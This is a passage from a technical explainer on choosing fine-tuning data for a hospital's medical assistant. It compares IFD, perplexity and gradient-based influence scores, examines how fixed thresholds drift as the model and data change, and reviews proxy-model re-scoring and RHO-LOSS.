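| Longest 5% of answers | 46.8 | 56.9 |
| Top 5% by IFD, scored with GPT-2 | 46.9 | 56.8 |

The old proxy, GPT-2, still picked good data for models released years later. But picking the longest answers worked equally well and required no model, so this experiment gives little reason to believe that GPT-2 can identify which examples are difficult for a larger model.

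In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) used IFD to select 10% of the data and obtained winning scores between 1.19 and 1.29 on two base models and two datasets. Specific skills sometimes declined. Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.6% on school mathematics when trained on the selected part of WizardLM, compared with 55.4% when trained on the full dataset. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) also found Superfiltering a strong competitor on Llama 2 models, and better than its own method in some configurations.

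Good results after training don't prove that the rankings agree, and most direct comparisons use rankings of whole datasets, not single pairs. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the rankings of the same data subsets obtained by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model on them. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that changes in training data generally affected the losses of 57-million-parameter and 760-million-parameter models in similar ways. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found correlations below 0.75 when the small models were trained with standard step sizes, and above 0.92 with much smaller step sizes. Ranking datasets is probably easier than ranking pairs, because errors on individual pairs average out.

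The choice of proxy also matters. *SPICE* (2026), which uses a different score, found that Llama 2 7B selected worse data for Qwen2 7B than Qwen2 7B did for itself, though the two are the same size. It also reports that small proxies were good enough to select data for models with about 70 billion parameters.

Even with a perfect ranking, the hospital would still have to decide where to put the threshold. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) studied preference data, in which each example contains a better and a worse response. It found that larger models could make good use of more of the data. The boundary between easy and difficult examples lay at 63.7% of the ranking for a 3-billion-parameter model, 71.2% for 7 billion and 81.3% for 14 billion.

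The hospital can therefore use a small proxy model to discard the easiest examples in a batch with some confidence. It should be less confident when using the proxy to pick the best 5%, where GPT-2 and Llama 2 disagreed most.

### Influence scores

Like perplexity, IFD does not reflect a new purpose such as insurance claims. An influence score estimates how much a training step on a candidate pair would lower the loss on a target set, which is a small set of examples of the task the operator wants to improve.

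The estimate uses the same approximation that describes forgetting, with target examples in place of old data. A candidate should help more when its gradient has a larger dot product with the target gradient.

For example, let the average gradient of the target set be (1, 1). A pair with a short answer has the gradient (4, 0), and one with a long answer has (1, 1). The dot products are 4 and 2, so the short answer looks twice as useful. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, found that the dot product systematically favors short answers, because an answer's gradient is averaged over its tokens and this average tends to be smaller for longer answers. Selecting by the dot product gave them markedly worse models, so they used the cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the magnitudes of both vectors. In the example, the cosine is 0.71 for the short answer and 1 for the long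 one, so the long answer now ranks higher.

Their full score adds up the cosines over several checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i\,\cos\!\left(\bar{g}_{\text{target},\,i},\ \Gamma_i(z)\right)$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the average step size in pass $i$ through the data, and $\bar{g}_{\text{target},\,i}$ is the average target gradient at the checkpoint saved after that pass. $\Gamma_i(z)$ is the update that Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, would make for the candidate. Adam scales the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients, so its update has a somewhat different direction from the plain gradient.

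Xia and colleagues obtain the checkpoints by training a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of the candidates for four passes. They then compute each candidate's update at each checkpoint and compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products. If the target set covers several tasks, each candidate receives its best score on any of them. Computing the compressed updates for about 270,000 candidates took 48 hours on one high-end processor. Ranking the candidates for a new target then took less than a minute, so the hospital could add the insurance task by supplying a few examples.

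The short training run is essential. Data selected using gradients from the untuned Llama 2 7B gave an average accuracy of 46.2% on three benchmarks, hardly better than the 46.0% for random data. With the training run, the average rose to 49.3%. The selected 5% beat the full dataset on one of the three benchmarks for Llama 2 7B and on all three for Mistral 7B.

The examples LESS selected also matched the target in more than topic. For a Bengali question about a passage, a keyword search selected a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise, while LESS selected an English question about a passage, which requires the same skill.

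A later re-test, *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It compared gradients with two kinds of embedding on five tasks. Greater similarity to the target examples reliably meant lower loss on them only when similarity was measured with gradients. But lower loss did not always bring better answers. When the team trained Llama 2 7B on the 500 or so closest pairs, one embedding method beat LESS on four of the five tasks despite a much higher loss. Random selection often did as well as the popular methods at larger selection budgets, and the embeddings matched or beat the gradients on a newer pool of candidates. A hospital should therefore compare an influence filter with random selection on its own data before paying to compute the gradients.

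Small proxy models can also reduce this computation. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that larger proxies generally selected better data, although on a few benchmarks the data a proxy selected gave better results than the data selected by the model it replaced.

Each score depends on different inputs and needs a different amount of computation:

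| Score | Inputs besides the pair itself | Computation for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | One scoring model | One pass through the model |
| IFD | One scoring model and the prompt format | Two passes |
| Influence (LESS) | Checkpoints, the state of Adam and a target set | A forward and a backward pass at every checkpoint |

None of these inputs includes the other pairs in the batch, so fifty copies of a new guideline all receive the same score, and a filter that keeps the highest-scoring pairs may keep all fifty. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for LESS, and *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (Su, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which every selected example came from a single source.

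### Difficulty and error

A high IFD score means the instruction did little to help the model predict the response. This happens when a correct response requires a skill the model lacks, but also when the response is wrong or off topic, or when the instruction is badly written.

Fu and colleagues rewrite the score in a form that shows how a wrong answer gets through. If $\Delta_t$ is the amount by which the instruction raises the log-probability of token $t$, then for a response of $T$ tokens:

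$$\mathrm{IFD} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\right)$$

For example, a question might ask for the maximum dose of a drug, with one token of the ten-token answer giving the number. The question raises the log-probability of each of the other nine tokens by 0.4. If the number is correct, the question raises its log-probability by 2, and the IFD is 0.57. If the number is wrong, the question lowers its log-probability by 2, and the IFD is 0.85. Both scores are below the usual limit of 1, so the limit removes neither answer, and a filter that selects high scores will choose the wrong dose over the right one. The limit works better against answers to an entirely different question, because the question then makes hardly any of their tokens more likely, but even these answers can score slightly below 1.

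A vague instruction such as "What about this one?" also produces a score near 1, however good the answer is. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) interprets a high IFD as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or unhelpful, so it treats the data Li and colleagues considered most valuable as poor. By contrast, *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports that a dataset's mean IFD rose from 0.642 to 0.682 after its instructions were improved. An operator therefore can't infer an instruction's quality from a high or low IFD.

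Familiar text can score high too. If a standard warning to see a doctor has a perplexity of 1.25 alone and 1.20 after the question, its IFD is 0.96, although the model already predicts it well. IFD alone doesn't identify redundant data, so a filter should also check the perplexity.

Some of the variation in scores has nothing to do with the content. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, replacing "average" with "mean" in a request to average four numbers made the score drop sharply. They also found that, with GPT-2 as the scoring model, about 22% of response tokens in their dataset hardly depended on the instruction. Their method ignores the least affected tokens, adds random noise to each example 30 times, and favours pairs whose scores stay high and stable. This raised the benchmark average by about 0.8 points over plain IFD. However, a steadier score doesn't mean the response is correct,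 and one that gives the wrong dose can still score steadily.

Even when the answers are correct, the hardest pairs may not be the most instructive. Han and Huang measured how much each pair helped a model with related instructions when placed in the prompt as an example. The top 10% of pairs by this measure and the top 10% by IFD overlapped by 10% in one dataset and 14% in the other, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

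Influence scores offer some protection against errors, because training on a wrong answer tends to make the model less likely to give the correct answers in the target set. Researchers had used this kind of score to find mislabelled training data before Xia and colleagues adapted it. But the scores can reveal only errors that affect the target examples, and a few dozen examples won't cover every drug.

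Another approach is to grade the answers. In *IterSelectTune*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) had the model answer each instruction, then asked GPT-4 to grade both that answer and the dataset's. They call a pair hard only if the model's answer scores no higher than the dataset's. If the dataset gives a wrong dose and the model gives the right one, a competent judge will grade the model's answer higher, so the filter will treat the pair as easy and drop it. But ties count as hard, so the filter can also keep pairs where the model's answer is already as good as the dataset's.

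Grading every pair with GPT-4 would be expensive, so the team trained a small classifier to predict its grades. A model trained on about 20% of a pool of 120,000 pairs beat one trained on the whole pool on most benchmarks, but a model trained on 10% did worse than the full-pool model on most test sets. The classifier predicts difficulty from the instruction alone, so once it replaces GPT-4, a wrong answer to a hard question passes the filter as easily as a right one. The hospital therefore needs a pharmacist or a trusted drug database to check the doses.

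## Why a fixed filter stops fitting the model and the data

Suppose the hospital sets up its filter in January and then leaves it alone. A reference model computes the IFD of each incoming pair, and the filter keeps the pairs that reach a threshold:

$$S_i = \{(x, y) \in D_i : s(x, y;\, \theta_{\text{ref}}) \ge \tau\}$$

Here $s$ is the score, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\tau$ is the threshold. The upper limit of 1 still applies but makes little difference below. *OPUS* (2026), which proposes a selection method for pretraining, calls this static selection and criticizes it for ignoring how the model changes during training. The rule also has no term for the assistant's purpose or for what a typical pair looks like this month, so it does not adjust when either changes.

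### When the model learns or forgets

In January, a pair about when to take a certain tablet gets an IFD of 0.75. This is above the threshold of 0.60, so the filter keeps the pair and the deployed model trains on it. If the same pair arrives again in February, its score is still 0.75, because neither the pair nor the reference model has changed. The filter will keep it every month, however well the deployed model can already answer the question. If a copy of the February deployed model scored the pair instead, the answer might have a perplexity of 2 with the question and 5 without it. The IFD would then be 0.40, and the filter would drop the pair.

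Forgetting causes the opposite error. Suppose the January model could already give the right doses for patients with kidney disease, so pairs about them scored around 0.45. Two months of training on insurance claims then damage this skill. The April model would score these pairs at about 0.80, but the filter still uses the reference model's score of 0.45 and rejects the examples that could repair the damage. Moving the threshold can't correct both errors, because raising it rejects more forgotten material and lowering it admits more learned material.

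Both errors are likely to occur together. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Performance changed reliably on 21% of benchmark questions after a minor Llama update and on 28% after a new generation of Qwen. The gain in average accuracy was the net result of many improvements and declines. The study measured changes in answers rather than filter scores, and it compared developers' releases rather than monthly tuning updates.

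Old scores also poorly predict what a model will forget. According to *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), the old version's confidence only partly explains which of its correct answers the new version gets wrong.

An up-to-date reference model would fix many of these errors but not all, because training can lower both perplexities in the IFD ratio. If the tablet answer's perplexity falls from 6 to 2 with the question and from 8 to 2.5 without it, the IFD rises from 0.75 to 0.80, even though the model now predicts the answer well.

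### When the data or the purpose changes

Typical IFD scores vary with the kind of instruction. Requests to edit a text tend to score low, and requests for stories tend to score high. If the hospital's discharge office starts sending requests to rewrite letters in plain language, the January threshold may reject most of them, even if the model is bad at the task.

Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023), in *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, found such differences in data for a Japanese voice assistant at Amazon. They scored each example by how much certain gradients varied between checkpoints. Small domains such as health and fitness tended to score higher than large ones such as home automation, and complex domains such as shopping scored higher than simpler ones such as video. Music and video also had different scores, although they were similar in size and complexity.

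One remedy is to normalise scores within each class, so that each example is compared only with others in its class, but this has had mixed results. In the voice-assistant data, it made selection worse. After 46% of the training data was removed, errors in recognising a request's domain rose by 3.6% with scores normalised within classes and by 1.5% with scores normalised over the whole dataset. On a public dataset of sentence pairs, normalising within classes gave slightly better accuracy (85.0% against 84.6%). A class with high scores may contain more useful examples, and normalising within classes then removes a difference that the filter should use.

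User requests can change substantially within a year. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared prompts that people sent to OpenAI models in 12 successive periods between April 2023 and May 2024. It used MAUVE, a similarity measure that is close to 1 for samples of the same kind of text and close to 0 for very different ones. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, compared with 0.96 for random samples. In a small set that the researchers read by hand, later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format.

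They then trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on older prompts and compared them with models whose training data extended to the test period. The models with older data lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Differences between groups of users mattered far more. A model trained on one group's prompts and tested on another's lost about 87% of comparisons and won 2%, although the groups' prompts were slightly more similar (0.61) than prompts from different periods. A moderate similarity score therefore doesn't show that a hospital's assistant will work well for a new department.

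Perplexity barely changed under these shifts. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models had seen so much varied text in pretraining that they could still predict the new prompts well. The study measured the perplexity of prompts, while an instruction filter scores responses, so the result applies only indirectly. Still, a steady average perplexity is weak evidence that the incoming data hasn't changed.

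Changing what a model is trained for changes the value of an example, even if the data and the model stay the same. *MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) measured the value of pretraining texts by training a model on each text for a single step and checking how far the loss fell on a reference task. Choosing texts with a collection of varied instructions as the reference task, instead of a word-prediction task, raised accuracy from 42.2% to 45.1% on easy science questions but lowered it from 59.1% to 56.2% on yes-or-no questions. The average over nine benchmarks barely moved (45.9% to 46.0%), so an operator who watched only the average would have missed that the new reference task favoured different skills.

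### A threshold and a quota on the same batch

Suppose the scores in the January batch follow a bell curve with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The threshold of 0.60 is one standard deviation below the average, so about 84% of the batch passes (5,050 of 6,000 pairs). In April the average is 0.55 and the standard deviation is the same. The threshold is now half a standard deviation above the average, so only about 31% passes (1,850 pairs).

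Whether this drop is a problem depends on its cause. If the hospital has updated its reference model and April's questions repeat earlier ones, the lower scores are correct and the filter is preventing useless training. If the batch contains many letters to rewrite, the filter is rejecting new material because of its format. If the hospital has switched to a reference model that scores everything 0.15 lower, the data has not changed, and a threshold of 0.45 would restore the old selection exactly. The pass rate is 31% in all three cases, so the operator has to read some of the rejected pairs to find the cause.

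*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) analyses a similar problem with language models that grade texts. It treats a grade as a weighted sum of criteria, plus an offset, passed through an increasing function. If a new version of the model changes only the offset, the texts keep their order, and a simple conversion turns old grades into new ones. If the order changes, no conversion works, because two texts with the same old grade can have different new ones. The operator of a data filter can therefore correct a change in the offset by moving the threshold, but has to re-score the data if the order changes.

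In their medical system, Lin and colleagues use a minimum IFD of 0.6, which they chose from the distribution of their generated data. They update the model that computes the scores but describe no procedure for updating the minimum. Their main accuracy test used the 10,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 30,000 instead of applying the minimum, so it did not test how the minimum behaves as scores change.

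A uniform shift in scores doesn't change which pairs a quota keeps. If the hospital always keeps the top third, it gets 2,000 pairs from each batch of 6,000, even as the lowest accepted score falls from about 0.74 in January to 0.59 in April. But a quota doesn't account for how much new material the batch contains. If the model already knows everything in the April batch, the filter still sends 2,000 pairs into training. These probably include the batch's errors, since a wrong dose tends to score higher than a right one. In a month with new guidelines on many drugs, the same quota might discard thousands of useful pairs. Some systems instead calculate a threshold from running statistics of recent scores, but this threshold also needs a lower limit for batches with nothing new.

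Normalised scores can change even when the model and the example do not. *Hidden Cartographer* (2026) distinguishes changes caused by the model's training from changes caused by recalculating minimums, maximums and medians on a different pool of data. For example, a filter might rescale each batch so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In a batch with scores between 0.5 and 0.9, a pair scoring 0.7 is rescaled to 0.5. If an outlier scoring 1.3 joins the batch, the same pair's rescaled score drops to 0.25.

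### How far rankings move during training

Training changes the order of the scores as well as their level, so a quota alone is not enough. *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively* (Jia, Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared the top 5% of examples by IFD before training and after the first epoch, which is one pass through the training data. After that epoch, 55.31% of the examples in the top 5% had not been in the first selection. In a dataset the size of Alpaca, this would replace about 1,440 of the 2,600 selected examples.

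Their method, IterIT, therefore selects data again before every epoch. It first computes the IFD of the whole dataset with the model it is about to train and keeps the top 15% as candidates. Between epochs, it re-scores only these candidates. For each epoch, it drops candidates with an IFD of 1 or more and selects 5% of the dataset from the rest. For the 52,000 pairs of Alpaca and three epochs, this requires 67,600 IFD calculations, compared with 156,000 for re-scoring the whole dataset each time.

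IterIT selects examples by their IFD multiplied by a diversity score, which is high for responses with many phrases that are rare in other responses. After selecting each example, it reduces the weight of that example's phrases, usually to a tenth, so that later choices tend to cover other content.

The team trained Llama 3 8B on four datasets and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Dataset | All pairs | Top 5% by IFD, selected once | Longest 5% of responses | IterIT |
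|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 47.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 58.7 |
| Alpaca with answers by GPT-4 | 53.6 | 60.5 | 60.0 | 62.2 |
| WizardLM | 56.6 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| Dolly | 55.8 | 58.3 | 59.1 | 58.8 |

IterIT beat one-time IFD selection on all four datasets, by between 0.5 and 3.5 points. These gains combine the effects of re-scoring and diversity. When Jia and colleagues ran the full method with the selection fixed at the start, average accuracy was consistently lower. They also tested IFD without the diversity score on Alpaca, where selecting once gave 55.21 and selecting before every epoch gave 56.29, a gain of 1.1 points from re-scoring alone. With re-selection, school mathematics improved from 51.5% to 57.5%, while one coding test fell from 38.5% to 36.8%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method scored within 0.4 points of choosing the longest responses on all three datasets tested.

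So replacing more than half of the selection improved results only modestly. Many examples near the cut-off are probably about equally useful, so swapping them does little harm. Su and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern with influence scores. Old and new rankings correlated at 0.95 or higher, but the old top 1,000 included only 78% to 90% of the new top 1,000.

IterIT's selections were much more stable than the 55% figure suggests. On Alpaca, the sets for the first and third epochs had about 83% of their examples in common. Turnover is limited because the diversity score doesn't depend on the model and every selection comes from the same 15% of the data. This restriction also leaves part of the filter fixed, since an example that ranks below the top 15% at the start can never be selected, even if the model later forgets its content. Jia and colleagues accept this because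 a larger pool let in more low-quality examples.

They recommend selecting between 1,000 and 5,000 examples per epoch. Larger selections did not improve the results, which they attribute to the longer wait before the next re-scoring. Another possible reason is that a larger selection has to include lower-ranked examples.

Rankings may change fastest early in training. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) repeatedly recalculated each example's weight during one fine-tuning run. The first set of weights correlated with the next four at 0.89, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.71, so most of the change happened by the third or fourth calculation. Jia and colleagues started from a Llama model without instruction tuning, which has to learn the basic answer format in its first epoch. A deployed model that has been through 20 rounds has already learned the format and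 may well change less.

### Predictors of an example's value

An IFD ranking can change even when what is worth learning stays the same, so Yu and colleagues compared predictions directly with measured value. They pretrained models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters on web text. Measuring each text's value with a separate training step would have taken too long, so they measured a sample and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict the rest. Every 10,000 steps, they took new measurements, updated the predictor and used it to choose a fifth of the available data for the next stage.

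They compared this updated predictor with two fitted only once, to checkpoints taken after 10,000 and 50,000 steps of training on random data. The correlation between estimated and measured values rose to about 0.7 by step 40,000 for the updated predictor, but was always below 0.5 for the fixed ones. Even the predictor fitted at 50,000 steps stayed below 0.5, which suggests that a more advanced reference model is no substitute for one that matches the model in training.

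The age of the fixed predictors may not explain the whole gap. They learned from models trained on randomly chosen data, so those models differed from the final model in more than the number of training steps. The updated predictor may also have benefited from the additional measurements it received at each stage.

Selecting data with the fixed predictors led to notably lower benchmark accuracy than selecting it with the updated predictor, especially early in training. With the updated predictor, average accuracy was 45.8% for the smaller model and 47.5% for the larger one, compared with 44.5% and 46.4% for random data. Selection took 21.7% of all computation for the smaller model and 11.5% for the larger.

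Individual texts moved far in the rankings. Among 80,000 texts, a Wikipedia passage about an American football game ranked second in value at step 20,000 but below 22,000th by step 30,000. A course page about forklifts rose from about 6,000th at step 10,000 to second at step 40,000. Yu and colleagues interpret such cases as a shift from simple stories towards factual and specialised material. But a text at the top of a noisy ranking is likely to fall in the next one anyway, so these examples probably exaggerate the usual movement.

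### Why timing affects an example's value

The effect of a training example depends on what the model knows when it sees the example and on what it learns afterwards. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, define this effect by a thought experiment. Take a finished training run, remove one example from a single step $s$, and repeat all the later steps with the same data in the same order. The effect is the resulting increase in the final model's loss on a test example. If training has $T$ steps, numbered from 0 to $T-1$, it is approximately

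$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx \eta_s\; g_{\text{test}}^{\top} \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] g_s$$

The vector $g_s$ is the example's gradient when the model trained on it, and $g_{\text{test}}$ is the test example's gradient in the final model. The matrix $H_k$ describes how the gradients of the batch at step $k$ change as the weights move, $\eta_k$ is the step size, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

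In a model with a single weight, each factor in the brackets is a number. Suppose later steps train on similar examples and each has $\eta_k H_k = 0.1$, so each multiplies the effect by 0.9. After 10 such steps, 35% of the original effect remains, and after 20 steps, 12%. The effect shrinks because, without the early example, the weight would have been further from its best value and the later examples would have moved it more in the same direction. If the loss on the later examples doesn't depend on this weight, $H_k$ is 0 and the full effect remains.

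The first pair about a new guideline therefore affects the final model less if 50 similar pairs follow it than if none do. Wang and colleagues point out that this differs from catastrophic forgetting, because the model may still retain the guideline perfectly. It would have learned the guideline from the later pairs even without the first one.

A stale score uses the wrong value of $g_s$ because it comes from a model that is no longer in training. Refreshing the score corrects this, but even a fresh score can't include the factors in the brackets, which depend on data that hasn't arrived yet. In April, for example, the hospital cannot know whether 50 more questions about the same guideline will arrive in May.

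Standard influence functions use only the final model, so they give identical examples the same score no matter when they appear in training. Wang and colleagues compared their own estimates with those from influence functions on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, where they could measure the true effect of a single example by removing it and retraining. Their estimates correlated strongly with the true effects, while the influence function estimates correlated only weakly. Their formula assumes plain gradient descent, so it is less exact for models trained with Adam.

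They also applied it to the pretraining of a 410-million-parameter model. Examples from a short initial phase had a large effect on the final model, and those from a long middle phase had little. After that, later examples had larger effects. Choosing data carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as choosing it throughout. Doing so only in the first 4% of training gave about half of the benefit. The early peak comes from the rapid changes in a newly initialised model, so it may not appear when a hospital tunes a model that already works.

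### From one training run to monthly rounds

All these measurements of changing scores and values come from within a single training run. No published study appears to have measured how a filter's scores drift over successive updates of a deployed model. Lin and colleagues come closest. They divided their data into five batches to simulate successive updates, and report that some moderately difficult pairs received lower IFD scores after they updated the scoring model, but they don't say how many pairs changed or by how much.

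Anand and colleagues used scores computed once to remove about half of the customer data used to train their voice assistant, then compared the resulting model with the original on real users for 11 days. Requests that the system could not act on fell by 1.2%, and the overall rate of predicted errors did not change significantly. For the least common 40% of requests, predicted errors rose by 0.6%, which was barely significant. One-time scores can therefore be good enough for one update, but the team did not reuse them for later ones.

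The single-run results could overestimate or underestimate the drift between monthly rounds. Yu and colleagues waited 10,000 steps between updates of their predictor, while the hospital's monthly training takes fewer than 50, so one round should change its model much less. But small changes can accumulate over a year, and the incoming questions and the assistant's purpose may also change, which they did not in these experiments. To measure the drift caused by the model alone, the hospital could keep its old checkpoints and one batch of pairs, score that batch with the January, April and December models, and count how many pairs each selection shares with the others.

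## Re-scoring with a proxy model that is updated too

A filter can keep up with the deployed model if the model that computes the filter's scores is trained on the same data. Lin and colleagues use this approach in their medical system, where a proxy model with 0.5 billion parameters computes the IFD scores for a deployed model with 14 billion. When the system deploys a new version of the large model, it also deploys a new version of the proxy.

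### One round of the system

At the start of round $i$, the system has a deployed model $\theta_{i-1}$, a proxy $\phi_{i-1}$ and a batch of new pairs. It then works through these steps:

1. The length filter drops pairs with short responses.
2. The diversity filter compares texts with one another, in order to drop near-copies.
3. The proxy $\phi_{i-1}$ computes the IFD of each remaining pair, and the filter keeps scores between 0.6 and 1.
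4. The software trains a LoRA adapter for $\theta_{i-1}$ on the selected pairs, which gives a candidate.
5. It compares the candidate with $\theta_{i-1}$ on a test.
6. If the candidate wins, it becomes $\theta_i$, and a proxy trained on the same pairs becomes $\phi_i$. If it loses, both old models stay.

Replacing the two models together keeps the filter from rejecting material that the deployed model still lacks. Suppose the hospital's March candidate loses, so the deployed model never learns the March answers. If the proxy had learned them anyway, it would give them lower scores in April, and the filter might reject them. The old proxy gives the same pairs the same scores as before, so the filter can select them again.

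Using a small proxy also keeps the filter from using as much computation as it saves. Scoring a pair takes two passes through a model, and each pass takes between a third and a half of the computation of a training pass because it needs no gradients. If the 14-billion-parameter model scored 30,000 pairs, that would take as much computation as training on at least 20,000 of them, so removing 20,000 pairs would save nothing in a single pass through the data. The proxy is 28 times smaller, so its scoring takes about as much computation as training the large model on 700 to 1,100 pairs.

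The published description has errors in the first two steps. Lin and colleagues give response length in sentences but set the minimum at 800, which would exclude practically every medical answer. They probably meant characters or tokens. The diversity formula subtracts the similarities between $m$ texts from 1:

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$$

The sum counts each pair of texts once, so it has $m(m-1)/2$ terms, but the formula divides by twice that number. Three identical texts form three pairs, each with a similarity of 1, so the formula gives 1 − 3/6 = 0.5, although identical texts should score 0. Since $D$ can never fall below 0.5, the system's threshold of 0.5 removes nothing. The actual software may well divide correctly, but a hospital that copied the printed formula would have no working diversity filter and no error message to reveal the problem.

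### How training changes a pair's score

Instruction tuning makes a response more likely after its instruction, which directly lowers the numerator of the IFD, the response's perplexity given the instruction. The denominator, its perplexity without the instruction, falls only as a side effect, as the model learns the wording. If the numerator falls by a larger factor, the score drops, so the proxy should give lower scores to material it has learned.

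Suppose a pair's response has a perplexity of 6 with the instruction and 8 without it, for an IFD of 0.75. After the proxy trains on the pair, the perplexities might fall to 3.5 and 7. The IFD is then 0.50, and the filter drops the pair if it arrives again. If they instead fall to 3.5 and 4.5, the IFD rises to 0.78 and the filter keeps the pair. The proxy predicts the response equally well with the instruction in both cases, but in the second it has also become much better at predicting it without the instruction. When the perplexity with the instruction is 3.5, the IFD falls below 0.6 only if the perplexity without it stays above 5.8.

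A short answer such as "5 mg once a day" probably behaves as the filter requires, because hundreds of answers look like it and even a well-trained model can't predict the dose without the question. But a model that has trained on a page of standard advice after a hip operation can continue it from the first sentence, even if the question is missing. The length filter favours long responses, so learned pairs that keep high scores may be common in this system, but Lin and colleagues don't report how many learned pairs stayed above the minimum.

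The proxy already computes the response's perplexity given the instruction, so a limit on that value would catch these pairs without extra computation. However, a single limit is unlikely to suit both billing codes and discharge letters.

The minimum IFD stays at 0.6 when the proxy changes, so the filter becomes stricter if training lowers the scores of all pairs, including those with new content. A quota avoids this. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) briefly tunes a 4-billion-parameter model on a varied subset of its data, scores the whole pool with it, and keeps the top tenth of the pairs that score below 1, about 1.75 million examples. It tunes the scoring model only once, though.

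### When the right answer changes

An updated proxy can also reject corrections. Suppose the hospital's assistant has trained for two months on answers recommending chemotherapy regimen A, and a new trial then favours regimen B. In a ten-token answer, one token names the regimen, and the question raises the log-probability of each of the other nine by 0.4, or 3.6 in total.

With a proxy that has never trained on the subject, the question might raise the log-probability of regimen B by 1. The total is 4.6, the IFD is exp(−0.46) = 0.63, and the filter keeps the pair. The updated proxy predicts regimen A, so the question might lower the log-probability of B by 4. The total is then −0.4, and the IFD is exp(0.04) = 1.04, which is above the upper limit of 1, so the filter rejects the new guideline.

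The same thing could happen when the right dose arrives after the proxy has learned a wrong one. In a longer answer, the other tokens would outweigh the name of the regimen, and the score would usually stay below 1. Nobody seems to have measured how often an updated proxy makes this mistake. Such mistakes would matter a great deal to the hospital, because changed guidelines are one of the main reasons to keep training. A person could review the pairs that score above 1 with the updated proxy but below 1 with the previous version, and there should not be many of them.

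### What the experiment shows

In their main accuracy test, Lin and colleagues selected the 10,000 pairs with the highest IFD from a pool of 30,000 and tested the models on 429 cases:

| Training data | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 290 | 67.6% |
| 10,000 selected pairs | 302 | 70.4% |
| All 30,000 pairs | 301 | 70.2% |

The selected third of the data was as good as the whole, since the difference between 302 and 301 is negligible. But even the gain of 12 over the untuned model could be chance. A net gain of 12 would be significant by the usual test only if tuning changed the outcome of no more than about 36 cases, for example by improving 24 and worsening 12. *Beyond the Mean* found reliable changes on 21% of questions after a minor Llama update, and the same rate here would mean 90 changed cases. The test also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7,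 which leaves some randomness in the choice of each token, so the same model could get a slightly different total on a second run.

The reported saving of 66.7% is the share of pairs left out of training. If we also count the computation used to score pairs with the proxy and train it on the 10,000 selected pairs, the saving in computation is a little over 60% for one pass through the data. That is still large, but it leaves out the computation needed to generate the pairs and run the test.

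A random selection of 10,000 pairs would have saved more, since it needs no scoring. Lin and colleagues did not train a model on a random selection, so we can't tell from their result whether the filter chose well. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better when trained on a random 5% of the data than on all of it. It is quite possible that any 10,000 of Lin and colleagues' pairs would have led to about 300 correct answers.

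The experiment gives even less information about the proxy updates. Lin and colleagues report no per-batch accuracy, no measure of forgetting, and no numerical comparison between an updated proxy and a fixed one. In March 2025 they wrote that their full quantitative analysis was still in progress. Those results do not appear to have been published since.

*LEAD* (2025), which proposes a method that selects data repeatedly during a single training run, shows what such a comparison could look like. Of the 15,000 examples that ranked highest at the start, 77% were still in the top 15,000 after one iteration, 98% after four and 67% in later iterations. An operator who checked only at the fourth iteration would therefore have concluded that re-scoring was unnecessary. Repeated selection also produced a better model than selecting once. This supports re-scoring in general, but the scores came from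 the model in training, so the result doesn't show that a small proxy can provide them.

### Comparing the current model with a fixed reference

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, use two models to separate what a model has not learned from what it cannot learn. Their method, reducible holdout loss selection (RHO-LOSS), scores an example by subtracting one loss from another:

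$$\mathrm{score}(x, y) = L(y \mid x;\, \theta_t) - L(y \mid x;\, \theta_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model in training at step $t$. The reference model $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is usually smaller and has trained on a holdout set of the same kind of data, kept apart for this purpose. The software computes the reference losses once, before training starts, so only the current model's loss changes during training. At every step, the software draws, say, 320 examples at random, computes their current losses, subtracts the stored reference losses and trains on the 32 examples with the highest scores.

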